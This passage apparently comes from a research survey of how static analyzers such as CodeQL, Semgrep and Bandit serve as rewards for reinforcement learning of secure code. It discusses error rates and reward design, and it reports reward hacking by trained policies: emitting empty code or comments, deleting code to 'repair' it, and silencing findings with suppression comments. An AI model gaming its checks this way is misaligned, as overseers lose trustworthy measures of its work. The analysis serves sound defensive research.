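*Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (Le, Jang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most directly useful figures for CodeQL. It presents FALCON, a system that attacks a program and judges what happens when it runs, and compares its judgments with those of CodeQL and other tools. The tests use CWEval, a benchmark of 119 security-critical tasks that covers 31 CWEs in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. CodeQL had a true positive rate of 33.58% and a false positive rate of 17.95%, so it missed about two thirds of the vulnerable cases and flagged more than one in six of the secure ones.

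The labels come from CWEval's tests. For each labeled test, Le and colleagues compared the tool's verdict with the label. They averaged the rates over nine runs, three each on code from GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They do not state which CodeQL queries they ran, which severities counted, or whether a finding had to match the test's CWE. Depending on these choices, a warning about an unused variable could count as a false positive, and a correct finding under a broader CWE number could count as a miss.

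Scoring a static analyzer this way is also difficult because each label belongs to one test, while CodeQL gives one verdict on the whole program. If a program resists one attack and fails to another, that verdict has to be wrong for one of them. CodeQL could also report a real vulnerability that no CWEval test exercises. The figures are therefore a reasonable estimate of how well CodeQL's verdicts predict the results of these tests, but a rougher estimate of how often CodeQL is wrong about the code.

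### What the errors do to the reward

Take the simplest reward, 1 for a clean program and 0 for a flagged one. A secure program earns 1 unless the analyzer wrongly flags it, and a vulnerable program earns 1 only if the analyzer misses it. Writing TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates and FNR for the false negative rate, the average rewards are

$$E[r \mid \text{secure}] = 1 - \text{FPR}, \qquad E[r \mid \text{vulnerable}] = \text{FNR} = 1 - \text{TPR}$$

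and the difference between them is

$$J = (1 - \text{FPR}) - (1 - \text{TPR}) = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

This difference is Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect analyzer and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. If it is negative, vulnerable code receives a higher reward on average than secure code.

With the CodeQL figures from CWEval, secure code earns 0.82 on average and vulnerable code 0.66, so the index is 0.16. Most of the reward goes to secure and vulnerable programs alike. Among 100 secure and 100 vulnerable programs, 82 of the secure ones pass, and so do 66 of the vulnerable ones. About 45% of the programs that pass are still vulnerable, down from 50% before the check. (An even split is close to the mix in the CWEval comparison, where CodeQL's overall accuracy of 56.68% implies that slightly more than half the cases were vulnerable.)

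GRPO subtracts the average reward of the group, so the part that all programs earn drops out and only the difference teaches the policy anything. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what follows for a policy that writes either good or bad programs. In a large group, the gap between the average advantages of good and bad programs is

$$\frac{J}{\sigma}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. When half the programs are vulnerable, a perfect analyzer gives a gap of 2. CodeQL's rates on CWEval give a gap of 0.36, less than a fifth of that.

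In this theory, the share of bad programs shrinks toward zero if the index is positive, stays the same if it is zero, and grows if it is negative. Rad and colleagues tested this prediction by training a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, to write Python while randomly reversing some of its rewards. Accuracy on new tasks rose when the index was positive and fell when it was negative. The rewards measured whether the programs worked, not whether they were secure, but the calculation is the same.

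False positives slow training in its late stages. If the analyzer never flags secure code, the theory predicts that the share of vulnerable programs eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of the number of updates, so halving that share takes about 1.4 times as many updates in total. If the analyzer flags even a small fraction of secure code, halving the share of vulnerable programs takes twice as many updates in total, because vulnerable programs are by then so rare that most of the variation in reward comes from false alarms.

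Two analyzers with the same index can still train a policy differently. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward signals, report such a case from the experiments by Rad and colleagues. At an index of 0.3, a policy scored 16.0 when most of the errors were good programs that lost their reward, and 14.6 when most were bad programs that gained one. Without errors it scored 20.8. (Papers on reward noise usually call a bad answer that earns a reward a "false positive". For an analyzer, that is a vulnerable program it fails to flag, so a false negative. The index is the same under either naming.)

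### Other measurements on model-written code

Three other studies allow a similar calculation, although they report precision, the share of flags that are right, instead of the false positive rate, or give only raw counts. If *v* is the share of programs that are vulnerable and *P* is the precision, then

$$\text{FPR} = \text{TPR} \cdot \frac{v}{1-v} \cdot \frac{1-P}{P}$$

*Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* has the largest hand-labeled set, with 1,080 GPT-4o programs, of which 39% were vulnerable. CodeQL caught 34% of the vulnerable programs with a precision of 67%, and Semgrep caught 54% with a precision of 52%. These figures imply false positive rates of 11% for CodeQL and 32% for Semgrep.

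Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) checked by hand a small sample of programs written by the model Mistral after training with SVEN, an earlier method for making code models safer. The check appears in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, an earlier version of *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation*. The text gives the sample size as 44, but the counts for each tool add up to 42. CodeQL caught 2 of the 21 vulnerable programs and raised no false alarms. With so few programs, its true positive rate could plausibly be between 1% and 30%.

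Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep and Bandit together, flagging a program if either tool did, and compared the result with evidence from neither tool. They counted only working programs. They used three very different Python benchmarks. SecEvalPlus has its own security tests, and many of its weaknesses have no code pattern that an analyzer could match. BaxBench tests web applications by attacking them while they run. RiskyPy consists of tasks chosen because Semgrep or Bandit had flagged a solution to them, and a language model judges whether the programs are secure.

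The table gives the results for all four studies. For the three benchmarks in the last study, the code model is DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. Where a study does not give false positive rates or indices, they are calculated from the published figures.

| Analyzer | Study | True positive rate | False positive rate | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | Le and colleagues | 34% | 18% | 0.16 |
| CodeQL | *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* | 34% | 11% | 0.23 |
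| Semgrep | Same study | 54% | 32% | 0.22 |
| CodeQL | Dai and colleagues | 10% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Bearer | Same study | 43% | 29% | 0.14 |
| Bandit | Same study | 14% | 10% | 0.05 |
| Semgrep or Bandit, SecEvalPlus | Lunghi and colleagues | 4% | 2% | 0.02 |
| Semgrep or Bandit, BaxBench | Same study | 32% | 36% | −0.03 |
| Semgrep or Bandit, RiskyPy | Same study | 94% | 86% | 0.08 |

Every index is below 0.25. Semgrep catches far more vulnerabilities than CodeQL in the GPT-4o programs, but it also raises about three times as many false alarms, so their indices are almost the same. RiskyPy is the extreme case, with a true positive rate of 94%, but the tools also flagged 86% of the secure programs.

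The figures from Lunghi and colleagues have limitations. The negative index on BaxBench rests on 68 vulnerable and 98 secure applications, too few to distinguish it from zero. RiskyPy's selection of tasks raises both rates. Its judge also agreed with each of the two engineers on only about 73% of programs, and labeling errors tend to pull an index toward zero. But SecEvalPlus has neither of RiskyPy's problems, and the tools flagged so little there that a reward would have been nearly the same for every program.

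Language models that read the source code also give many wrong verdicts. In the CWEval comparison, GPT-5.2 caught 72% of the vulnerable cases, more than twice CodeQL's share, but it also flagged half of the secure ones, for an index of 0.22. In the hand-checked sample of Dai and colleagues, Llama3.3-70B flagged all 42 programs, so it missed no vulnerable ones but had an index of zero. FALCON's fixed rules for judging a program as it runs had an index of 0.95 on CWEval, but their task was easier because the benchmark supplied the attack and the rules only had to recognize whether it had worked.

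### Random errors and errors tied to a pattern

An index of 0.16 would be less worrying if the errors were random, meaning that their probability depended only on whether the program was secure. Every secure way of writing a query would then earn a higher average reward than every vulnerable way, and enough samples would reveal the difference. At CodeQL's rates, about 60 secure and 60 vulnerable programs are enough for that difference to reach twice its standard error, compared with one of each for a perfect analyzer.

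Policies can learn from surprisingly noisy rewards of this kind. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics experiment in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which gives an index of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a standard test, compared with the 75.85% it reached without the errors. But in the same experiment, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the researchers reversed only 30% of the rewards.

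Most of a static analyzer's errors are systematic, meaning it repeats the same mistake whenever a certain pattern appears. Sampling more programs does not average these errors out, because the policy receives the wrong reward every time it uses the pattern.

Suppose that CodeQL's error rates on CWEval come entirely from patterns, so that it always passes some forms of program and always flags the rest. Two thirds of the vulnerable programs and 82% of the secure ones are then in forms that pass. The policy can earn the full reward by no longer writing the flagged forms. If it keeps the others in their old proportions, 45% of its programs are still vulnerable. Every rollout then earns 1, so every advantage is zero and learning stops. With random errors at the same rates, the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts that the vulnerable programs would eventually disappear.

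The measured error rates also change during training. In this example, the analyzer catches a third of vulnerable programs at the start and none at the end, although its rules stay the same. A measurement from before training can therefore be badly out of date by the end, so the trainer needs fresh labels from later versions of the policy. Gupta and Joshi report a similar drop for a different type of checker, which judges answers without a reference solution. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing the answers got stronger.

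Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested pattern-tied errors directly. They name static analyzers as checkers that may have such errors, but used arithmetic problems, where they could know every correct answer and plant the errors themselves. The results depended on the direction of the error:

- When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain mathematical notation, the model dropped the notation and reached nearly the same accuracy as with a perfect checker, only later.
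- When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin with it. The arithmetic stayed mostly sound, but accuracy leveled off at 64.3%, against 85.6% with a perfect checker.
- When the word was "python", the model began to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

For an analyzer, the rejected notation corresponds to secure code that it wrongly flags. The policy can recover if the analyzer accepts another secure way to do the task. The accepted words correspond to vulnerable code that passes, and here the outcome depended on what else the model learned with the word. Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even when the checker wrongly accepted very few answers at the start, so an average error rate can't be used to predict collapse. Their models were small and the errors artificial, so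 the results show what can happen but not how often it happens with CodeQL or Semgrep. They still suggest that a trainer should count the vulnerable programs the analyzer missed and also read them to find what they have in common.

### What an average over weaknesses hides

Suppose that half the training prompts invite SQL injection and half invite missing authorization, and that half of the programs for each are vulnerable. The analyzer catches 90% of the SQL injections and flags 10% of the secure database code, for an index of 0.8. It has no rule for authorization and passes all of those programs, so its index there is zero. Over the whole set, the true positive rate is 45%, the false positive rate is 5%, and the index is 0.4. The signal is strong for half of the prompts and absent for the other half, but the overall index could be mistaken for a weak, useful signal on all of them.

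The index can also be zero because the analyzer flags everything. Semgrep's rule about servers that listen on 0.0.0.0 could have this effect on some BaxBench prompts. If every program that the policy samples for a prompt triggers the rule, secure and vulnerable programs both get a reward of 0. The policy can then get a reward only by breaking the program or by writing the required setting in a form that the rule does not match. The rule does not fire on every program that follows the instructions, since Semgrep and Bandit flagged only about a third of the working applications by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

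Even a good index for a single weakness can be misleading under GRPO, because GRPO compares programs only within a prompt. For example, an analyzer might check 100 programs for each of two prompts. For the first prompt, 90 programs are vulnerable and the analyzer flags all 100. For the second, 10 are vulnerable and it flags none. Across all 200 programs, it flags 90 of the 100 vulnerable ones and only 10 of the 100 secure ones, which gives an index of 0.8. But within each prompt every program gets the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the verdicts.

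The analyzer in this example has detected risky tasks rather than vulnerable programs. This can easily happen when a rule fires on an operation the task requires, such as opening a user-supplied web address. To check for this, a trainer can calculate the index separately for each prompt that has both secure and vulnerable samples, then average the results. The same labeled programs work for both calculations if the sample includes several per prompt.

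### Combining two analyzers

If one analyzer misses two thirds of the vulnerabilities, how much a second one helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. The simplest assumption is that their errors are independent, meaning that among vulnerable programs, and also among secure ones, a flag from one tool does not change the probability of a flag from the other.

Let the first analyzer have a true positive rate of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 0.1, and the second 0.4 and 0.15. If a flag from either is enough to reject a program, a vulnerable program passes only when both miss it, with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, so the pair's true positive rate is 0.70. A secure program passes with probability 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765, so the false positive rate is 0.235. If both analyzers must flag a program to reject it, the pair's true positive rate is the product of the two true positive rates,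 and likewise for the false positive rate.

| Rule | True positive rate | False positive rate | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First analyzer alone | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Second analyzer alone | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Flag if either does | 0.70 | 0.235 | 0.465 |
| Flag only if both do | 0.20 | 0.015 | 0.185 |

Requiring both tools to flag a program removes nearly all the false alarms, but it lets through 80% of the vulnerable programs and has a lower index than either tool alone. Accepting a flag from either tool gives the best index here. If half of all programs are vulnerable, 28% of those that pass under this rule are vulnerable, compared with 45% when both tools must flag a program.

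Real analyzers rarely have independent errors, because some vulnerabilities are hard for all of them to detect. Suppose half of the vulnerable programs contain SQL injection, which each of two tools catches 80% of the time, and the other half lack an authorization check, which neither tool can detect. Each tool catches 40% overall. If their errors were independent across all the programs, the pair would catch 64%. But if their errors are independent only among the SQL injections, the pair catches 96% of those and none of the missing checks, or 48% overall.

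The 1,080 programs from GPT-4o show the same effect with real tools. CodeQL caught 34% of the vulnerable programs and Semgrep caught 54%, so the overlap would have been 18% if their errors were independent. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* reports an overlap of 30%. Semgrep caught nearly everything that CodeQL did, so together they caught 58%, compared with the 70% expected from independent errors. Adding CodeQL to Semgrep raised the true positive rate by four percentage points and the false positive rate by about five, and the index stayed at roughly 0.22.

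One program that both tools passed shows a blind spot they share. The program was supposed to redirect visitors only to addresses on a trusted domain, and it checked each address against a text pattern. An attacker could bypass the check with an address that put the trusted domain before an @ sign and the real destination after it. Whether the check was good enough depended on how browsers read unusual addresses.

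Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, report a much larger shared gap. They used Z3, a program that solves logical and arithmetic constraints, to look for flaws in 250 programs by five language models, and it proved 90 of them faulty. Semgrep and Bandit together flagged 2 of the 90, and CodeQL flagged none. Both hits came from a rule about an unsafe text function that happened to be in the same programs, not from the flaws Z3 had proved. A typical flaw was the C expression `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, which reserves memory for *n* integers. If *n* is large enough, the product exceeds what the computer can store and wraps around to a small value, and the program then writes past the end of the memory it reserved. Pattern matching and taint analysis do not do the arithmetic needed to find this.

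Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the tool behind these proofs. The tool also selected the 90 programs, so the sample could not include vulnerabilities that only CodeQL can find. In addition, a proof that some value of *n* causes an overflow does not show that an attacker can supply that value. The 98% miss rate therefore does not estimate how often these analyzers fail in general. It does show that, for this type of flaw, the index is practically zero whether one analyzer is used or three, and no way of combining their votes can change that.

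Tools can also share false alarms because their rules overlap. Lunghi and colleagues note that Semgrep and Bandit both have rules for common patterns, including `eval`, `pickle` and shell commands. Language models acting as judges can share errors too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models made such similar errors that their votes carried about as much information as two independent votes.

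A trainer should therefore apply the combined rule to the labeled programs and count its errors, since multiplying the analyzers' separate error rates can give a very inaccurate estimate. The trainer should again count errors separately for each weakness, because a second analyzer that adds nothing on average may still be the only one that detects a particular weakness.

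## Turning findings into a reward for reinforcement learning

An analyzer returns a list of findings, but reinforcement learning needs one number for each program. The trainer has to decide which findings count, how to score them, what to do with answers with nothing to analyze, and how to add a score for whether the program works. Each decision creates ways to earn the reward without writing secure code, and policies have learned several of them.

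### Which findings count

The reward usually depends on a severity threshold. Liu and colleagues set CodeGuru to report findings of medium severity or higher, and counted any answer with such a finding as a violation. Lunghi and colleagues counted Bandit's findings on the same basis. For the f-string in `show_user`, a severity threshold works better than a confidence threshold, because Bandit gives its SQL injection finding medium severity wherever the string is. Moving the string out of `execute()` lowers only the confidence.

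A severity threshold does not address uninformative rules. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026) reports that Semgrep flagged 46.5% of vulnerable C and C++ cases and 47.9% of fixed ones. Almost two thirds of the findings came from one generic rule that fired equally often on both. The results were similar for the rules in Semgrep's security category alone, which flagged 45.8% of vulnerable cases and 47.0% of fixed ones. The coverage tests can identify such a rule, and the trainer can then exclude it by name.

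The trainer also has to decide whether a finding must match the weakness that the prompt is about. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026) replaces the analyzer with a language model trained to judge rollouts, which is given the CWE to look for. This avoids penalties for unrelated false alarms, but a policy could remove an SQL injection, add an unsafe shell call and still earn the full reward. REAL's detector avoids this problem by counting every weakness it covers, but false positives from any of its rules can then affect the reward.

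### Scoring the findings

REAL and PurpCode both use a binary score, which is 1 if there are no findings that count and 0 otherwise. The policy therefore gets no reward for fixing two of a program's three flaws.

A weighted score gives partial credit by subtracting more for severe findings than for minor ones. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026), for example, turns Bandit's findings into a score between 0 and 1. The weights have less effect under GRPO than they appear to, because GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. If two of four rollouts are clean and earn 1.0, and the other two have a trivial finding and earn 0.9, the advantages are +1 and −1. They would be the same if the finding were critical and those two rollouts earned 0. Severity matters only when rewards in the group also differ for other reasons. Leaving out a rule is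 therefore better than giving it a small weight if the trainer would not want to enforce it at full strength.

Weighted scores also depend on how the analyzer counts findings. CodeGuru seems to report one command injection under three CWE numbers, so a score that subtracts for each number would triple the penalty. Counting each rule once per line avoids this. Even then, a count may be no more informative than the verdict. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, the number of Semgrep findings had an AUROC of 0.495, no better than chance. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen vulnerable case has more findings than a randomly chosen fixed one, with ties counting half.

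A score based on a count can use the total number of findings or the number per line. A total penalizes long programs, since more code gives the analyzer more to flag, and the policy may learn to leave out features. Dividing by length rewards padding. A program with two SQL injections in 20 lines has 0.1 findings per line, and adding 80 harmless lines cuts that to 0.02 without fixing anything. The binary score doesn't depend directly on length, although a long program still has more chances to trigger a rule.

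### Answers that leave nothing to flag

An analyzer that cannot parse a program usually reports no findings. If the training software treats "no findings" as "clean", broken code receives the full security score.

The SecureCodeRL results seem to contain this error. Sijwali and Saha asked three models to solve programming problems and checked the answers with Bandit, plus a simple text search:

| Model | Valid Python | Security clean |
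|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-6.7B | 83.4% | 96.3% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 48.9% | 99.5% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 20.2% | 99.7% |

StarCoder2 produced the fewest valid programs but has the best security score. About 80% of its answers were not valid Python and only 0.3% failed the security check, so nearly all of the invalid ones must have counted as clean. A trainer can prevent this by parsing each program before running the analyzer and giving those that don't parse a separate score.

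An empty program is harder to catch, because it is valid Python and has no vulnerabilities. When Yao and colleagues first trained on their detector's verdicts alone, using prompts from CyberSecEval, the policy learned to produce empty code or only comments. Liu and colleagues had the same problem with PurpCode, whose policy learned to write no code because that always counts as "secure".

PurpCode's solution was to require code for the full reward. On prompts that test secure coding, the rewards are:

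- 1 if the answer contains code and CodeGuru passes it
- 0.8 if the answer refuses and contains no code
- 0 if CodeGuru flags the code

Liu and colleagues give refusals partial credit of 0.8 because some requests should be refused, and because refusing is better than writing vulnerable code. If the policy's code for a prompt would pass CodeGuru with probability *p*, writing it earns an average reward of *p*, so refusing earns a higher reward whenever *p* is below 0.8.

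The effect of this partial credit within a GRPO group changes during training. Early on, a group of eight might have four flagged programs, three refusals and one clean program. The clean program then has an advantage of +1.34 and each refusal +0.87, so the policy learns mostly to refuse. Later, with six clean programs and two refusals, each clean program gets +0.58 and each refusal −1.73. Refusing can therefore be a temporary stage, as long as the policy still writes some clean code to compare it with. Liu and colleagues also trained on harmless security questions, with no reward for refusing them. The finished 14-billion-parameter model answered 97.3% of a set of harmless coding requests with code that CodeGuru passed, up from 83.9% for the original model.

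These rules do not check whether the code does what the prompt asked. PurpCode gets its functional signal from a separate set of 46,000 coding prompts with tests. On a security prompt without tests, a program that only prints "hello" would qualify for the full reward because it contains code and the analyzer finds no problems in it.

Suppression comments are another way to avoid findings, because most analyzers apply them by default. Developers use them to silence false alarms. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) describes the problem in a tool from Cisco that runs Semgrep. The tool flags the line `return eval(data)` but not `return eval(data)  # nosemgrep`, and its reports do not show that a comment suppressed anything. In a reward, that comment would raise the security score from 0 to 1 without changing how the program behaves, so functional tests could not catch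 it. Semgrep's `--disable-nosem` option makes it ignore these comments, and Bandit's `--ignore-nosec` does the same for `# nosec` comments. Deleting all comments before the analysis also works.

Finally, the analyzer may crash, run out of time or be unable to decide. Le and colleagues faced the last of these with FALCON, which attacks programs as they run. During training, they give a security score of 0 only when an attack has visibly succeeded, and 1 otherwise, even when no attack produced usable evidence. They reason that repeatedly penalizing correct code would push the policy toward overly defensive programs that work less well. If the same rule counts a static analyzer's timeout as clean, the policy may learn to write programs that are slow to analyze. Leaving rollouts without a verdict out of the update avoids both problems, as long as there are few of them.

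### REAL: adding a functional score

Yao and colleagues responded to the empty programs by rewarding function as well as security. REAL calculates two scores for each program. The security score is 1 if the detector finds no vulnerability and 0 otherwise. The functional score is the share of the task's unit tests that the program passes. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the program does not run} \\ \alpha\, r_{\text{security}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{tests}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

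where α sets the balance between the two. REAL averages them, which makes α equal to 0.5. REAL trains with PPO rather than GRPO.

The policies were Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For security, Yao and colleagues trained and tested them on two sets of Python tasks. SecCodePLT+ has 655 training tasks and 164 test tasks on a range of weaknesses. SafeSQL has 339 and 85, all of them about database queries. The researchers also trained the models on each score separately, and compared them with models fine-tuned on correct, safe solutions. On SecCodePLT+, the 7B models did as follows, with each figure showing the share of the test tasks:

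| 7B model | Passes all tests | Passes the detector | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.299 | 0.390 | 0.110 |
| Fine-tuned on solutions | 0.866 | 0.512 | 0.463 |
| Rewarded for tests only | 0.780 | 0.348 | 0.287 |
| Rewarded for security only | 0.341 | 0.835 | 0.287 |
| REAL | 0.756 | 0.829 | 0.616 |

REAL solved 101 of the 164 tasks by both measures, compared with 18 for the untrained model and 76 for the fine-tuned one. Even with the scores combined, REAL came within three percentage points of the best single-reward result on each measure. But the detector used for evaluation also supplied the reward, so the joint score measures how well the policy learned to satisfy the detector and the tests, and is not an independent measure of security.

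Fine-tuning produced more working programs than REAL at every model size on SecCodePLT+. At 0.5B, it also had the better joint score, 0.457 to REAL's 0.396. Yao and colleagues attribute the 0.5B result to the small model's limited capacity, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce good programs that the model already sometimes produces. The untrained 0.5B model met both criteria on 6 of the 164 tasks.

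Only some of the policies trained solely on security collapsed into empty programs. On SecCodePLT+, the share passing all tests rose from 0.299 to 0.341 at 7B, but fell from 0.281 to 0.159 at 3B and from 0.128 to 0.073 at 0.5B. The effect of a security-only reward on function therefore depended on the model, and perhaps on the prompts, since the empty programs appeared on a different dataset.

On SafeSQL, the untrained 7B model passed the detector on 88% of the tasks, but after training on tests alone it passed on only 6%. This may be because building a query with string formatting is an easy way to get the right rows, and ordinary tests do not penalize it. After training with both test and security scores, the model passed the detector on every SafeSQL task and passed both the detector and the tests on 86%.

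In one SafeSQL example, Yao and colleagues show programs from three stages of training the 0.5B model. The first inserts user input directly into the query and uses AND where the task asks for OR. The second uses placeholders but still has the wrong condition. The third gets the condition right and also converts the input to a number before using it. They observed that the security score generally levels off before the functional score. This makes sense for SQL injection, because the same repair works in almost every task, but each task needs its own query.

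A weighted sum lets the policy make up for a low score on security or function with a high score on the other. With equal weights, a vulnerable program that passes every test earns 0.5, and so does a clean program that runs but passes none. The analyzer's errors reduce the effect of the security score below its weight α. If the analyzer's Youden's index is *J*, secure programs earn on average α*J* more than vulnerable programs that work equally well. With equal weights and CodeQL's index of 0.16 on CWEval, the difference is only 0.08, which a vulnerable program can make up by passing another 16% of its tests.

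### The effect of one broken program

The penalty of −1 also influences how GRPO treats vulnerable programs. Consider REAL's reward with equal weights and four rollouts for a prompt that asks for `show_user`:

- A parameterized query that passes all tests earns 1.0.
- An injectable query that passes all tests earns 0.5.
- A parameterized query that passes half the tests earns 0.75.
- A program with a syntax error earns −1.

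The mean is 0.3125 and the standard deviation is 0.778. The injectable program's reward is above the mean, so its advantage is (0.5 − 0.3125) / 0.778, or about +0.24, and the update makes it more likely. If the broken program is left out, the mean rises to 0.75, the standard deviation falls to 0.204, and the same injectable program gets −1.22. (These figures divide by the number of rollouts when calculating the standard deviation. Software that divides by one less gives +0.21 and −1.00.)

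The table shows the advantages under four ways of handling the broken program:

| Broken program | Safe, correct | Injectable, correct | Safe, half correct | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns −1 | +0.88 | +0.24 | +0.56 | −1.69 |
| Earns 0 | +1.18 | −0.17 | +0.51 | −1.52 |
| Counts as clean, earns 0.5 | +1.51 | −0.90 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| Left out | +1.22 | −1.22 | 0 | none |

With the penalty of −1, the update still favors the safe, correct program over the injectable one, so a policy that often writes both will move toward the safe one. The danger is greatest when the group contains no safe program. If the group has three injectable programs that pass all tests and one broken program, each injectable program gets +0.58, and the update moves the policy toward writing injectable code.

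This happens when enough of the programs are broken. If the programs that run earn 0.75 on average, an injectable program with a reward of 0.5 has a positive advantage once more than one rollout in seven is broken. If broken programs receive 0 instead of −1, the threshold is one in three. Weak policies at the start of training can easily exceed either threshold. PPO has a similar problem. Its second network will predict a low reward for a prompt on which the policy often writes broken code, and an injectable program can earn more than predicted.

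Fine-tuning the model before reinforcement learning reduces the effect by making broken programs rarer. Leaving broken programs out of the group removes the distortion, but also the pressure to write code that runs. A milder penalty reduces the distortion while keeping some of that pressure. Multiplying the security and functional scores, instead of adding them, gives the injectable program a reward of 0. In this example, the advantages then match those in the second row of the table, even with a reward of −1 for the broken program.

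A trainer can also calculate the advantage for each score separately and add the results. If the security comparison includes only the three programs that run, the injectable program gets −1.41 for security. It gets +0.90 for function if the broken program has a functional score of 0, so its total is now negative (−0.51) despite its good functional score.

Le and colleagues retrained the 3B and 7B models with GRPO on REAL's two scores, again weighted equally, with eight rollouts per prompt. Their formula has no separate penalty for code that does not run. A broken program would therefore get a functional score of 0, and its total would depend on whether the detector treats it as clean, as in the third row of the table. A problem with that row is that a program with a syntax error and a working but injectable program count as equally bad. These details can change which programs the policy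 learns to write.

### A security score that never changes

Sijwali and Saha's reward gives functionality a weight of 0.6 and security, as measured by Bandit, a weight of 0.4. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder with PPO on competitive programming problems, then tested the fine-tuned starting model and three PPO variants on 20 prompts each. Bandit flagged none of the answers, so every program received the full 0.4 for security, and the average total reward was between 0.40 and 0.41.

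A constant security reward like this has no effect on what the policy learns, because GRPO cancels it by subtracting the group's mean and PPO's value network learns to predict it. Training on the combined reward for function and security therefore has the same effect as training on function alone.

The tasks explain part of the result. Most competitive programming problems ask for a program that reads some numbers, does a calculation and prints the answer, with no database, web server or password. Unparsable code probably explains another part, because one PPO variant wrote valid Python for only 3 of the 20 prompts and was still 100% clean. Bandit may have flagged some programs during training, but the small evaluation cannot show whether it did. Sijwali and Saha describe the study as a pilot and do not claim that it improved security.

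SecureCodeRL's functional score also gives partial credit, so that a policy that fails nearly every test can still learn. A program scores 0.2 if it is valid Python, 0.4 if it runs without an error, 0.6 if it prints anything, and up to 1.0 depending on the share of tests it passes. But the line `print(1)` gets a functional score of 0.6 and, with the constant security score, a total of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76 out of 1. In the evaluation, the best variant passed at least one test on only one of the 20 prompts. Staged rewards help only if the policy later passes tests, so a trainer should track the test pass rate separately from the total.

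Even a security score that varies across the dataset can be constant within most groups. Naik, Xie and colleagues, in *Secure and Useful Models are Reasonable*, encountered this while competing in Amazon's 2025 Nova AI Challenge as the Carnegie Mellon team PURPL3PWN3RS. Amazon gave the defending teams a weakly aligned 8B model, and they had to make it refuse malicious requests and write secure code. For an answer that a language model judged harmless, the team's reward was

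$$r = m \cdot \frac{a}{5} \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{800}{x}\right) - v$$

Here *a* is a helpfulness rating from 1 to 5, *x* is the length of the answer in tokens, and *v* is 1 if CodeGuru flags the code and 0 otherwise. The factor *m* is 1 if the answer contains code exactly when a reference answer does, and 0.5 if not. A helpful, clean answer of normal length scores 1, and a CodeGuru finding reduces that to 0. Leaving out expected code halves the score, which is still higher than the score for code that CodeGuru flags.

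The model already handled about 90% of the prompts safely, and nearly 90% of all prompts had zero advantage. The team rebalanced the data by adding conversations in which the model had written vulnerable code, but 87.5% of the prompts still had zero advantage. They suspect the five rollouts for each prompt were too similar.

Liu and colleagues compensate for such prompts by adjusting how many prompts they sample. After each step, PurpCode calculates the share of prompts whose rollouts earned different rewards, then divides the target number of useful prompts by that share. For example, if the target is 64 and only a quarter of the last batch was useful, it samples 256 next. This keeps the size of the updates steady, but in this example the policy has to generate, and the analyzer has to check, four programs for every one that contributes. It also cannot help with a weakness that the analyzer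 never flags, since the security score for those prompts is always the same.

### Functional scores without tests

Most prompts that invite a vulnerability come without unit tests. Wu and colleagues therefore measure function indirectly, by comparing each rollout with the answer that the model gave to the same prompt before training. Their score for length depends on the change in the number of lines:

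- 1 if the rollout is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original answer
- −0.5 if it is between 30% and 50% shorter
- −2 if it is outside both ranges

They add a score for how similar the two programs' syntax trees are. The security score is 2 if their reward model classifies the program as safe and 0 if not. Assuming that the parts are added together and that similarity runs from 0 to 1, an empty program scores 2 − 2 + 0 = 0, which is worse than the 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 for an unchanged vulnerable program. A lightly edited safe program scores close to 4. The reward allows for longer programs because most security repairs add code, such as a check on the input.

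The method requires few resources, but it assumes that the untrained model's original answer was right. If that answer was based on a wrong reading of the task, the reward favors keeping the error. It also discourages repairs that require a different structure, even when they work.

The PURPL3PWN3RS team tried several indirect measures when training a second model, the refiner, which receives a program and has to return a version without vulnerabilities. The initial reward was +1 if CodeGuru passed the new version, 0 if CodeGuru flagged it, and −1 if the refiner returned no valid code. The refiner soon learned to "repair" programs by deleting all of the code, despite the −1 penalty.

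Naik and colleagues then multiplied the reward for clean code by its similarity to a known repair, measured by how many characters would have to change to make the two match. The deletions stopped, but the model also learned much less. A program can have many good repairs, and this reward penalized any that differed from the known one, even if the only difference was a new comment.

Using a language model as judge was more successful. It rated each repair from 1 to 5 for thoroughness and for preserving the program's function. A clean repair received a reward of 1 if rated 5, 0.9 if rated 4, and 0 if rated 1. The judge reliably recognized trivial repairs but was less consistent in choosing between 4 and 5, so those two ratings receive nearly the same reward.

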